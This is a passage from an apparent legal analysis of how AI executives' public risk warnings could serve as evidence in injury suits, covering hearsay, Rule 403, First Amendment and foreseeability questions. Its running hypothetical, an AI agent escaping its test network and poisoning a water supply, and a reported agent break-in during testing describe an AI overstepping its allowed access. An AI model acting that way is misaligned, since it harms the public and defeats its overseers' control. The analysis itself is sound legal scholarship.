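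One court has already excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts explaining why he had left, which Musk wanted to use in his lawsuit against the company. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the posts were hearsay. Musk said he would offer them only to show that he had no reason to sue earlier, not for their truth. She found them irrelevant to that point because he had already hired lawyers to investigate in 2023. The order does not discuss whether the executive was still employed when he posted, so it leaves the timing question open.

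Christiano is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, not a current or former employee. His post estimating the chance of losing control of AI is easiest to use against him personally. Using it against the foundation would require proof that he spoke for the foundation or that the post concerned his duties there. Using it against the company would be harder still, because he is not one of its directors.

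Since December 2024, the federal rule has also covered a party whose potential liability derives directly from someone else's. If another company bought the developer after the accident and took over its liabilities, the residents could use any statement against the buyer that they could have used against the developer. The drafters' note to the Federal Rules of Evidence excludes statements the speaker made after the transfer, because otherwise the developer's former chief executive could sell the company and then create evidence against its new owner. Another memorandum from the California Law Revision Commission discusses California's separate provisions on statements by predecessors.

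Finally, a plaintiff may want to use one developer's warning against a competitor. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the same sentence in 2023, but a plaintiff cannot on that basis use Amodei's later 25 percent estimate against the other two men's companies to prove the size of the risk. Each man adopted only the sentence he signed, not what the others later said. Meta's leaders did not sign, and their competitors' signatures do not make the extinction statement admissible against Meta as an adopted statement.

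### No need for personal knowledge or expertise

An ordinary witness may testify only to what he knows first-hand, and an expert needs relevant qualifications and a reliable method. Neither restriction applies to party admissions. A developer therefore could not use them to exclude its chief executive's statement as a guess, even though nobody has observed an AI catastrophe and the executive may have no training in estimating rare events.

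The best-known case on this point is *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center, Inc.*, decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in 1978. Rescuers found a three-year-old boy badly cut inside a yard where Kenneth Poos, an employee of a wildlife center, kept a wolf named Sophie on a chain. Poos had been out, but after talking to people at the scene, he left a note on the door of the center's president saying that Sophie had bitten a child. The minutes of a later directors' meeting record a discussion of "the incident of Sophie biting the child."

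No witness had seen a bite. The trial judge excluded the note, the minutes and a later remark by Poos because Poos had no personal knowledge of the incident, and the jury found for the defendants. The appeals court disagreed with the judge and held that the note was admissible against Poos as his own statement. According to LexPlug's summary of *Mahlandt*, an employee's statement about his work is also admissible against his employer, whether or not he knew the underlying facts. The minutes were admissible only against the center, since Poos had not attended the meeting.

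The drafters explained this leniency by the adversarial nature of trials. A party can hardly complain that it could not cross-examine itself, and it can still explain what it said. This argument is less convincing when the speaker is a junior employee, which is roughly what worried the State Bar committee in California.

A court can also admit a statement that is wrong. In the wolf case, an expert testified that the boy's wounds did not look like wolf bites, and the boy's father thought that parallel scars on his son's thigh matched the barbs on the fence, so Poos may have been wrong. A jury could likewise hear Amodei's estimate and decide that it was a poor guess.

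### Quotations in news reports

A newspaper quotation from an executive contains two out-of-court statements, the executive's to the reporter and the reporter's to the readers. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 805, a plaintiff needs an exception to or exclusion from the hearsay rule for each. The executive's statement may be a party admission, but the reporter's is not, because the reporter does not speak for the company.

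Musk wanted to use sworn testimony from Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, about a *Wall Street Journal* article on Altman's removal from the company in 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California excluded the parts tied to the article because she had not written it, and reading it aloud would not make it admissible. But the judge found that a lawyer could properly ask McCauley and another former director, Helen Toner, about an article in *The Economist* because they had written it.

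A plaintiff who has only a news report can look for a recording of the event or call the reporter to testify. The cheapest option is often to ask the company to admit in writing that its executive said the words. If the company does so, its response is a judicial admission that the executive said them, although the company may still deny that they are true. This would be useful for Altman's 2015 stage remark, which exists in versions with and without "sort of".

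None of this prevents a plaintiff from quoting *Fortune* in a complaint and finding the original before summary judgment.

### Statements offered only to show knowledge

Some statements matter because someone made or heard them, whether or not they are true. The drafters' notes in the US Code give the example of a carmaker that cancelled a dealer's franchise and offered customers' complaint letters as its reason. The letters were not hearsay when used to show why the company acted, even if every complaint was false.

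Emails sent to an AI developer can be the same kind of evidence. Suppose an outside researcher had emailed the developer a month before the accident to warn that its agents could escape its test network. The residents could use the email to show that the developer had received a warning, but the email alone could not be used to prove that the agents had that ability.

The residents can also make some use of a competitor's statements this way. If the developer's safety team had circulated Amodei's remarks, that would help show what the team had heard about AI risk, but not that his 25 percent estimate was correct.

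An executive's statements can show what he believed. When he told the Senate committee that AI agents might soon attack water systems, he showed that the possibility had occurred to him. A plaintiff could offer the testimony for that purpose even if a judge would not admit it as proof that agents had the ability. What the head of a company knows about its business generally counts as the company's knowledge.

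A statement admitted only for this purpose would not be enough to prove the residents' strict liability claim, which requires a risk that is both foreseeable and highly significant. Evidence of what the executive expected bears on foreseeability, but the residents would need other evidence, or a statement admitted for its truth, to show how large the danger actually was.

### Relevance and unfair prejudice

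Even if a statement gets past the hearsay rule, a judge may exclude it for another reason, according to materials for California lawyers from the Contra Costa County Bar Association (2024).

Relevance is easy to establish under Federal Rule 401, which requires only that evidence make a fact that matters to the case slightly more or less likely. The executive's Senate testimony about power and water systems plainly qualifies. His 10 percent estimate of an AI catastrophe barely qualifies, because it concerns the future of the whole technology and is weak evidence about one agent in one test.

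Rule 403 is the more serious obstacle. It lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Section 352 of California's Evidence Code is similar. Prejudice is unfair if the evidence may lead jurors to decide the case for an improper reason, such as anger at an industry or fear for their own children. Hurting the company's case is not enough, since all good evidence hurts the other side.

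The developer would argue that the case is about chemical burns suffered by sixty people, not human extinction. A juror who hears that the defendant's chief executive gives AI a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe may want to punish the company for that future risk instead of deciding who should pay for these injuries. Admitting the estimate would also invite days of expert argument about whether AI threatens humanity.

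The residents have a good reply on their strict liability claim, because Section 20 requires them to prove a highly significant risk, and they cannot do that without discussing how severe the harm might be. The word "substantially" in Rule 403 also favors admission. A judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, so the judge can consider the estimate on that question without the jury hearing it. Courts worry much less about prejudice when no jury is involved.

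That makes a split ruling plausible. The judge could consider everything when deciding whether running the agent was abnormally dangerous, but let the jury hear only the Senate testimony on the negligence claim. If the developer conceded that it had foreseen attacks on water systems, it would have a better chance of keeping the 10 percent estimate from the jury, because the estimate would then add little except fear.

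A judge can also admit a statement but limit how the jury may use it. Under Rule 105, if a statement is admissible against only one party or for only one purpose, the judge must tell the jury so when a party asks. In a suit against five developers, the judge might admit Amodei's estimate as evidence against Anthropic and tell jurors to ignore it when considering the other four. It is doubtful how well jurors can do that, and the other four would argue for excluding the estimate altogether.

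Under Rule 106, if one side offers part of a statement, the other may require that the jury hear, at the same time, any other part that in fairness belongs with it. DRI's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence Effective December 1, 2023* (2023) describes a change that allows this even over a hearsay objection. The amended rule also covers unrecorded speech.

The change is useful to developers because a company generally cannot offer its own reassuring statements for their truth. The party admission rule covers those statements only when the company's opponent offers them. If a plaintiff played the first half of Altman's line about the end of the world, OpenAI could insist that the jury also hear the part about great companies, and Anthropic could do the same with the optimistic half of Amodei's answer. Anthropic would have more trouble using Rule 106 to bring in an optimistic essay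 he wrote a year earlier, since the jury can understand his answer without it.

### The extinction ruling in Musk v. OpenAI

A federal judge has already decided how much a jury may hear about extinction risk. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and others, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a commercial enterprise. He planned to call Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has worked on AI for almost 50 years.

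OpenAI tried to exclude Russell's testimony. Local News Matters reported that at a hearing on March 13, 2026, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk to humanity at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, which compounds to roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade. The lawyer argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that a risk existed.

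On March 25, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed three of Russell's four opinions: that AI is a powerful technology, that it poses substantial risks of misuse and malfunction without further progress in controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway. She excluded the fourth, that the risks could become "potentially catastrophic" if not adequately addressed.

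Her first reason was that Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own opinion, and an expert may not merely relay other people's hearsay. Her second was that, to the extent the opinion relied on those unsupported numbers, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as proof.

Both reasons concerned the numbers, which led to a second argument on April 30, before the jury entered the courtroom. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide about the risk of a catastrophic event. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates, and OpenAI objected that the slide violated her order. Her reasoning gave Molo's argument some support, but she had excluded the whole opinion. She then ruled that Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all.

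This time the judge relied on the subject of the case. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She refused to let the trial get sidetracked. Molo protested that "we all could die" and that OpenAI presents itself as a company working to prevent such risks. The judge found it ironic that his own client was developing the same technology.

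eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* reports that Russell could still tell jurors about cybersecurity threats and misalignment when he took the stand the following Monday. Musk had already told the jury that AI could kill everyone, in explaining why he helped found OpenAI. His fears were part of why the charity was founded, whether or not they were justified.

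A developer in an injury case will certainly cite the ruling, but it should carry little weight. The judge excluded an expert opinion, which must have a reliable basis, whereas an executive's estimate offered against his own company does not need one. If Musk had offered a statement by Altman about extinction against OpenAI, the objection about conduits would not have applied, but the objection about prejudice still would have.

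The size of the danger was also irrelevant to a dispute over a charity's promises, but in a suit under section 20 the plaintiff must prove it. Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged the difference when she said that a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI's risks. A trial judge's ruling on evidence also does not bind other judges, and she left room to reconsider hers if either side opened the door to the subject.

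Given the ruling, a plaintiffs' expert who collects executives' catastrophe estimates and reads them to the jury is likely to face the same objection. The residents should offer the executive's own statement as a party admission and have their expert explain separately, using tests or past incidents, how dangerous such agents are.

### Free speech and testimony to legislatures

The developer's last objection rests on the First Amendment, which protects both speech and the right to petition the government. Warnings about AI are speech on a matter of great public importance, and the developer might argue that the law punishes it for speaking if a warning can help a plaintiff win damages.

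The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), a criminal case in which it upheld a state law that allowed longer sentences for offenders who chose their victims because of race or certain other characteristics. Mitchell argued that people would hide their opinions because prosecutors would use their past remarks to prove motive. The Court answered that the First Amendment does not prohibit "the evidentiary use of speech" to prove motive, intent or the elements of a crime.

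Mitchell's case was criminal, but the opinion also cited an employment discrimination suit in which the Court had allowed the same use of speech. The reasoning fits an injury claim even better. The residents want compensation because an agent poisoned their water. They would have the same claim if the executive had never spoken in public, and his words only help to prove what he foresaw.

The justices found Mitchell's fear that people would censor themselves too speculative, because it assumed that someone would suppress bigoted opinions in case he later committed a serious crime. A developer could argue that self-censorship is a more realistic risk in its case, because it runs risky systems every day and its lawyers read its executives' speeches. That distinction is fair, but it does not overcome the Court's separate statement that speech may serve as evidence.

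The same opinion offers developers a narrower argument. It cited *Dawson v. Delaware*, in which prosecutors at a sentencing hearing showed that the defendant belonged to a white supremacist prison gang. The Court found a First Amendment violation because the evidence proved only his abstract beliefs. A developer could argue that an executive's general pessimism about the distant future is also just an abstract belief. That argument fails for the Senate testimony, which described almost exactly what happened. It works for a remark with no connection to the accident, but a judge should exclude such a remark as irrelevant anyway.

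That testimony raises the question of petitioning. In the US Supreme Court case *Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company accused a union and large mine operators of conspiring to drive small operators out of business. Part of the alleged plan was to persuade the Secretary of Labor to set a higher minimum wage for companies selling coal to a federal agency. The Court held that joint efforts to influence public officials do not violate antitrust law, even if they are meant to eliminate competitors.

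According to a footnote in the opinion, the lobbying could not be the basis for liability, but the trial judge could still admit evidence of it to show the purpose and character of the other conduct at issue. The judge had to consider the evidence probative and not unduly prejudicial. The immunity therefore bars liability for the petition itself but does not automatically keep its contents from a jury.

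The footnote concerns purpose in an antitrust case rather than foresight in an injury case, but the distinction between suing over a petition and using it as evidence still applies. The residents would use the executive's testimony before the Senate committee to show that, a year before an agent attacked a water system, he knew one might. They would not seek damages for the testimony itself.

The plaintiffs' lawyer would still have to use the statement carefully. Suppose the same executive had also urged the senators to reject an AI safety bill. If the lawyer asked the jury to punish the company for opposing the bill, that would be an attack on the company's petition to the government, and the judge should stop the argument. The judge might also exclude the passage about the bill while admitting the one about water systems.

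## Proving that the danger was foreseeable

Once the judge has admitted the executive's statements, the residents in the water utility case must use them to show that the danger was foreseeable, as section 20 requires. Whether the risk was also highly significant is a separate question, which depends on its probability and severity.

### What section 20 requires

The drafters of section 20 treated knowledge of a danger as a reason for strict liability. In their 2005 draft, quoted by Simons, they wrote that a defendant who knows an activity is risky is "deliberately engaging in risk-creating activity for the sake of the defendant's own advantage". It seems fair for such a defendant to pay when someone gets hurt, even if it was careful.

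Section 20 does not require proof that the defendant actually knew of the danger. According to the drafters' comments on negligence, which Zipursky (2009) discusses in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, it is enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk. The comments also treat finding out how likely an injury is as sometimes part of reasonable care. A developer therefore cannot make a danger unforeseeable by declining to test for it.

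The standard is the same in negligence, but courts apply it to narrower questions. To decide whether the defendant was careless, a jury weighs the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. Foreseeability also matters to proximate cause, the rule that limits which injuries a careless defendant must pay for. In most states, judges also consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. The Third Restatement disapproves of that practice, and Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, notes that courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have abandoned it.

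Under section 20, the residents must convince the judge that the activity as a whole was foreseeably dangerous, meaning that a reasonable developer would have recognised that running such agents could seriously injure people even if everyone took care. They do not have to prove that the developer should have noticed the gap in its test network.

### The plaintiff's best argument

A developer whose chief executive has publicly described a danger cannot easily claim that no reasonable company would have seen it. The developer would have to argue that the executive's fears were unreasonable, which is even harder if the heads of its main competitors signed the same warning.

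Because the standard is objective, the argument has some force even against Meta, whose leaders mostly dismissed the danger. A plaintiff could show that Meta's staff had heard its competitors' warnings and argue that a reasonable company would have taken them seriously. Meta would answer, correctly, that informed people disagreed, but a danger can be foreseeable even if some experts don't believe in it.

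*T&E Industries, Inc. v. Safety Light Corporation* (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 1991), a case about radium, gives plaintiffs useful support. T&E, an electronics manufacturer, sued the corporate successors of the United States Radium Corporation, which had extracted radium from ore in Orange, New Jersey, from about 1917 to 1926. The company dumped the residue, which still contained about a fifth of the radium, behind its plant. In 1979 a state inspector found high radiation levels on the site, which T&E owned by then. T&E later moved out.

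The defendant argued that strict liability should apply only if the radium company had known in 1926 that the discarded residue was dangerous. Radium gives off radon gas, and scientists did not generally accept that radon causes lung cancer until the 1960s. The court framed the question more broadly. The company knew that employees who handled radium should wear protective clothing and that some who had swallowed radium paint had developed cancer. One of its presidents had cut off his own fingertip after radium lodged under the nail. The court reasoned that anyone in a business this hazardous should realise that every part of it could cause harm.

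The evidence included a 1943 letter to the War Department from the company's president, who was trying to renegotiate a government contract. He wrote that no exact formula could show how much injury a given exposure might cause, but admitted that "a hazard does exist". AI executives who give catastrophe estimates often similarly acknowledge a danger while saying they have no precise way to measure it. The radium letter suggests that a danger can be foreseeable despite such uncertainty.

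The case has limits as a precedent for AI. The court applied the Second Restatement, whose six factors do not mention foreseeability, and it left open whether strict liability requires knowledge. The radium company also knew the hazards of the specific substance it threw away, whereas an executive who fears a future superintelligence may not know the hazards of the agent his company is testing today.

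### How closely the warning must match the injury

Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to point to the particular chain of events. The residents would say that AI agents can hurt people by breaking into the systems that run public services. The developer would say nobody could have predicted that its agent would find an unknown route out of a sealed network, choose this utility and change the dose of this chemical.

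Courts usually favor a general description of the danger when they decide whether a defendant was careless. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally careless, because the law does not require a driver to foresee the exact injury.

Courts are more likely to adopt the particular description when they use foreseeability to decide whether a duty existed. Cardi reviewed cases from every state and found that most courts examine the plaintiff's specific injury or risk at that stage. A judge in such a state could reject the residents' negligence claim before a jury heard it. Their strict liability claim avoids this problem because it does not depend on a duty to take care.

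Several scholars argue that in AI cases, courts should require only a general match between the danger a developer could foresee and the harm that occurred. Weil argues that a developer should be liable in negligence if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if it could not have anticipated the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch, another legal scholar whom Abungu discusses, reaches a similar conclusion about categories of harm. Abungu wants courts to treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. He reasons that developers choose to build systems that perform well but are hard to understand, and should not escape liability by pointing to the resulting unpredictability.

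Categories that wide would exclude very few injuries. Abungu accepts this on the question of whether a duty existed, and relies on the later stages of a negligence case to limit liability. Strict liability also limits which injuries count, but the jury never decides whether the developer was careless. A judge applying section 20 therefore has more reason to insist on a closer match.

Some of the executive's warnings in the water utility case match the accident more closely than others. His signature on the extinction statement is the weakest evidence, because the statement does not explain how AI would cause harm. The residents could argue that anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody must realise that it might burn sixty people. But a homeowner who worries about an asteroid has not foreseen that a loose roof tile will hit a pedestrian. The signature mainly prevents the executive from claiming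 that it never occurred to him that AI could physically harm anyone.

Suppose he had also written on the company's blog that developers might lose control of their agents. That warning would match how the accident began, when an agent left its test network and did things nobody had asked it to do. It would not show that he expected anyone to get hurt, because an escaped agent might only steal data or waste computing time. The residents would need other evidence linking an escape to bodily injury, such as an engineer's testimony that many water systems accept commands over the internet.

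The Senate testimony supplies that connection. The executive named water systems as a target and AI agents as the attackers, and he said that no human would need to give the order. People drink the water that such systems treat, so poisoning is an obvious result of an attack, even though he did not mention caustic chemicals or burns. The developer could still argue that he was describing a possibility rather than an expectation, but that argument is more about the size of the risk than whether anyone could foresee it.

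Such a precise warning also has a drawback for the residents. If the executive knew that agents might attack water systems, a jury may ask why the company did not disconnect its test computers from the internet. As with any skipped safeguard, that helps the negligence claim but hurts the strict liability claim. A vaguer warning about loss of control is weaker proof of foreseeability but does not suggest an easy precaution.

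### Harm of the kind that made the activity dangerous

Even if running the agent was abnormally dangerous, the developer does not have to pay for every injury that follows. Section 29 of the Third Restatement limits liability to harms resulting from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (reproduced in Reynolds and Scales, 2010). The New Jersey court applied an equivalent rule from the Second Restatement in the radium case, and found that a danger to health was the kind of harm that made handling radium abnormally dangerous.

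This limit can exclude harms that were foreseeable. In the drafters' standard example, a father gives his child a loaded gun and she drops it on someone's foot, breaking a toe. Giving a child a loaded gun is careless because she might fire it, so that carelessness does not make the father liable for the broken toe. Yet Zipursky points out that anyone could foresee a child dropping a gun. An AI equivalent would be a fire in the developer's server room that burns a technician. The fire is foreseeable, but it was caused by ordinary electrical equipment, not by the agent's ability to attack other computers.

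Under this rule, a plaintiff who relies too heavily on extinction risks losing. If the residents persuade the judge that AI is abnormally dangerous because it could wipe out humanity, the developer will answer that chemical burns are a different kind of harm. The residents should define the danger more broadly from the start, as the risk that an agent will take control of physical systems and injure people. The drafters support this approach in their comments, where they tell courts to consider the whole range of harms that the conduct risked and then ask whether the plaintiff's injury falls within it. That range would include mass death and also much less severe harms, such as the burns to the sixty residents.

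Strict liability also excludes people who were hurt because they approached the activity for their own benefit. In Simons's example, a neighbour injured by an escaped zoo animal can rely on strict liability, but a visitor to the zoo has to prove negligence. A customer injured by an agent she had hired would probably be in the visitor's position. The residents had never used the developer's products, so they resemble the neighbour.

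### Warnings about future systems

Many of the public warnings were about AI that did not yet exist. The developer can argue that its executive feared a later, far more capable system and had no reason to fear the agent in this test.

The law of dangerous animals offers a comparison. Under the traditional rule, which about half of US jurisdictions have overridden by statute, a dog's owner is strictly liable for a bite only if he knew or had reason to know that that dog was abnormally dangerous. The rule applies even though, as Simons observes, anyone can foresee that a dog might bite. A tiger's owner is strictly liable even without such notice, because tigers are dangerous as a class. The developer would argue that its agent is like a dog that had never bitten anyone, and the residents would argue that it is like a tiger.

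Section 20 concerns the danger of an activity, which favors the residents, but they still have to show that the warning and the accident involved the same activity. The best way to show this is to identify an ability that the executive warned about and the agent had. If he warned about agents that can break into industrial control systems, and the company's tests showed that this agent could do so, it makes little difference that he was speaking about the future. A warning about superintelligence does not apply as easily to a model that is good at hacking but otherwise less capable than people.

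The dates of the warning and the accident also matter. When the executive told the senators that attacks might come "soon", he gave the company a reason to check each new agent for the ability. A warning he gave only after the accident would not show what he had foreseen, unless he revealed that he had held the same view earlier. If the accident came after July 2026, the residents would have better evidence than any speech, because by then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. After that, no developer could plausibly call an escape from a test purely theoretical.

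### OpenAI's defense in the Florida State University case

OpenAI is already arguing about foreseeability in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

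A company whose chief executive has warned of human extinction may still be telling the truth when it denies that it foresaw a shooting. A life insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones, and OpenAI can likewise expect that some ChatGPT users will plan violence without knowing that a particular user is doing so. Altman's signature on the extinction statement is not evidence that OpenAI knew about the shooter.

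The plaintiff's better reply is that she does not need to prove that the company knew the shooter's plans. She can argue that a reasonable company would have expected some violent people to confide in a chatbot and would have designed the product accordingly. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similarly broad view in a 1998 case quoted in *Abusing "Duty"* (2006), holding that people must avoid acts that will foreseeably harm others, even if they do not know who will be hurt or how. Florida's courts are not bound by that decision, and a judge there may well demand more specific notice before making a company responsible for a stranger's crime. Records of what the shooter typed would be much more useful for showing such notice than executives' statements about extinction.

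A deliberate crime would also complicate a strict liability claim. Under section 522 of the Second Restatement, an operator remains strictly liable even if a third party's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct contributed to the harm. But the section leaves open whether the same is true of intentional acts, according to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016). In a state that follows it, the developer would remain strictly liable even if a water utility had failed to install an update, but might not if a gunman had decided to kill. The developer could not treat its own agent's attack as a third party's crime, because the law does not regard software as a person.

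### Tobacco, asbestos and climate change

In the best-known lawsuits over what an industry knew, plaintiffs have used evidence that companies privately knew of dangers they publicly denied. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where US cigarette executives responded to evidence against smoking by deciding to call for more research. Asbestos plaintiffs later relied on 1930s letters in which industry executives discussed keeping quiet about the mineral's dangers. Cities and states suing oil companies over climate change allege that the companies publicly cast doubt on warming that their own scientists had forecast.

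Those plaintiffs needed internal documents to show what the companies knew, but a plaintiff suing an AI developer can start with a blog post or a recording of a Senate hearing. This makes it much easier to prove that the company's leaders recognised a danger.

The same openness weakens any claim that the company concealed the danger. Jurors in tobacco cases had reason to be angry when they learned that cigarette makers had misled their customers. If an AI executive told the Senate about the danger, jurors may think he behaved honestly, though they may also wonder why he kept building the technology.

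A developer can warn candidly about a danger in general and still conceal something specific. Suppose the executive warned the public about agents attacking water systems but did not disclose a test in which his own agent had broken into one. The warning would not excuse his silence. The radium company behaved somewhat similarly in 1943, when its president acknowledged the hazard to the War Department and the company sold its contaminated land without removing the residue.

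Public warnings also let a developer argue that everyone knew about the danger. By arguing this, the developer concedes that the danger was foreseeable, but it may be able to shift some of the blame. It could say that the utility had heard the same warnings and should have installed its security update.

The developer would have more difficulty claiming that the residents accepted the risk. In the radium case, the Supreme Court of New Jersey explained that people assume a risk only if they encounter it knowingly and voluntarily. Someone who buys contaminated land "as is" without knowing about the contamination has not assumed that risk. Residents who had read about AI and extinction still did not know that someone was testing a hacking agent that could reach their water supply.

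Kayser-Bril believes that AI executives talk about extinction to draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. If he is right, the warnings are weaker evidence of what the executives believed. But a developer could hardly make that argument in court, because it would be admitting that its chief executive had misled the public.

### When developers admit they do not understand their systems

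Some scholars rely on a different kind of statement, in which developers acknowledge how little they understand their own technology. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues for strict liability partly because AI's creators have acknowledged that they don't know what it can do, for good or ill. Henson sees the same combination of enormous power and poor understanding in nuclear energy, and proposes an insurance scheme like the one in the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that established insurance for nuclear plant operators and capped their liability.

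Developers' acknowledgements that nobody understands their AI systems are a good reason to doubt that careful engineering can remove the danger. They are less straightforward as proof that the danger was foreseeable, because a developer can reply that nobody can foresee the dangers of a system they don't understand.

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people are bad at predicting how AI systems will behave because the systems often fail in ways a human would not. Developers, unlike their customers, know to expect surprises, and they are best placed to investigate. Rane concludes that the foreseeability of harm from AI depends largely on how diligently developers look for it. A developer that admits it cannot predict its agent's behavior has therefore identified a risk, even if it cannot describe the accident that will follow.

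On its own, this reasoning would make almost any new technology foreseeably dangerous, since few inventors fully understand their inventions. It is much more convincing when the developer also knows that the unpredictable system could do serious physical damage. The executive in the water utility case knew this, because he had told the senators so.

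## Proving that the risk is highly significant

The residents in the water utility case can now show that a reasonable developer would have recognised the danger. Section 20 also requires them to prove that the danger was highly significant and would have remained so even if everyone involved had taken reasonable care. The executive's Senate testimony does little to prove this, because he said that agents might attack water systems but not how likely this was or how many people it might hurt. His estimate of a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe looks more useful because it at least gives a probability.

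### How likelihood and severity combine

A risk can be highly significant because accidents are likely, or because an unlikely accident would be disastrous. Blasting is the traditional example of an activity in which accidents are likely. Writing for the Indiana Supreme Court, Molter (2024) noted that the state's common law has treated blasting as abnormally dangerous for well over a century. The damage is usually local. In that case, a blast meant to break up a quarry's rock wall leveled the quarry's asphalt plant.

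A large dam illustrates the other possibility. Suppose a blasting company has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one bystander, and a dam above a city has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of collapsing and killing 5,000 people. The blasting company causes 0.01 expected deaths a year and the dam causes 0.5. The dam therefore poses fifty times the risk, although its accident is a hundred times less likely.

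Multiplying in this way helps to compare risks, but section 20 contains no formula or threshold, so the judge has to decide how much danger is enough.

The older test in section 520 of the Second Restatement treats the degree of risk and the severity of the harm as separate factors. If a disaster would be vast but its chance is remote, the severity factor supports strict liability much more than the degree factor does. In *In Re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation*, which concerned a nuclear site in Washington State, a federal court said that judges must consider every factor and that one alone is not necessarily enough. But the court also quoted a comment by the drafters that a risk may justify strict liability if it is unusual "because of its magnitude". A plaintiff who relies on severity can cite that comment, but would be wise to bring evidence on the other factors too.

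Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* reprints the Third Restatement's comment on why blasting is the model case for strict liability. The blasting company acts for its own benefit and almost certainly knows the dangers. Harm is likely despite all reasonable precautions, and the blast causes it with no real contribution from the victim or anyone else.

The agent in the water utility case fits most of this description, but the utility had put off a security update that might have kept the agent out. Section 20 counts only the risk that remains when all actors use reasonable care, so the developer can argue that a careful utility would have removed the danger. The residents would answer that an update fixes only known flaws, and that a good hacking agent finds new ones. They therefore need evidence of how often such an agent could break into a well-maintained utility.

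### From 25 percent to one developer's risk

Suppose another plaintiff sues Anthropic and offers as evidence Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". That figure covers the whole field and every kind of bad outcome. To turn it into the risk that section 20 describes, the plaintiff must multiply it by the share of bad outcomes that involve physical harm, the share of those traceable to Anthropic, and the share of those that would happen despite reasonable care.

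The table shows the calculation twice. Only the 25 percent figure comes from Amodei. The shares and the death toll are invented and are not estimates of Anthropic's actual risk.

| Input or result | Higher case | Lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI goes very badly | 25% | 25% |
| Share involving physical harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share traceable to this defendant | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Share remaining with reasonable care | 0.4 | 0.1 |
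| **Chance of the relevant catastrophe** | **1%** | **0.025%** |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Expected deaths** | **10,000** | **250** |

The probability of this catastrophe is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.01 in the higher case and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00025 in the lower case. Expected deaths are an average rather than a forecast, because even in the higher case there is a 99 percent chance that the catastrophe never happens.

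A judge who accepted either set of inputs could reasonably call the risk highly significant, because even 250 expected deaths is far more than an ordinary blasting company causes. The developer would therefore dispute the inputs.

The two results differ by a factor of forty, entirely because of shares that Amodei never mentioned. If the plaintiff put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent instead of 25, each result would fall by a factor of only 2.5, so the choice between those estimates matters less than the choice of shares.

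The plaintiff would need other evidence for each remaining input. Amodei could testify about which outcomes he had in mind, which would help establish the share involving physical harm. An expert who can compare developers' models and security would need to estimate Anthropic's share of the danger. Market share is a poor measure of that share, because a small company whose model is stolen could cause more harm than a large company that guards its model well.

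The last share is the hardest to prove, partly because nobody knows what level of care Amodei was assuming. If he meant that AI has a 25 percent chance of going very badly even if every developer is careful, the plaintiff should not reduce the figure to account for care, and the result in the higher case would be 2.5 percent. If he was assuming that competition would make developers careless, reasonable care might remove most of the danger.

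How a developer releases its models also affects this share. Ramakrishnan points out that once a company posts a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) online, it can no longer monitor the model or correct flaws, and users can remove the safeguards. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can do more to limit harm after release. A plaintiff might therefore prove a larger remaining risk for an openly released model, but the defense may argue that reasonable care would have included keeping the weights private.

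### Extinction and the size of the activity

Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. His estimate needs one fewer adjustment because extinction is plainly physical harm. With 10 percent and the shares from the higher case, the probability is 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.8 percent. The death toll rises from one million to about eight billion, which makes 64 million expected deaths.

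A judge should want solid evidence for the probability of extinction, and not rely on its severity alone. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. If that were enough, the developer could fairly object that anyone who could tell a story connecting an activity to human extinction could call that activity abnormally dangerous.

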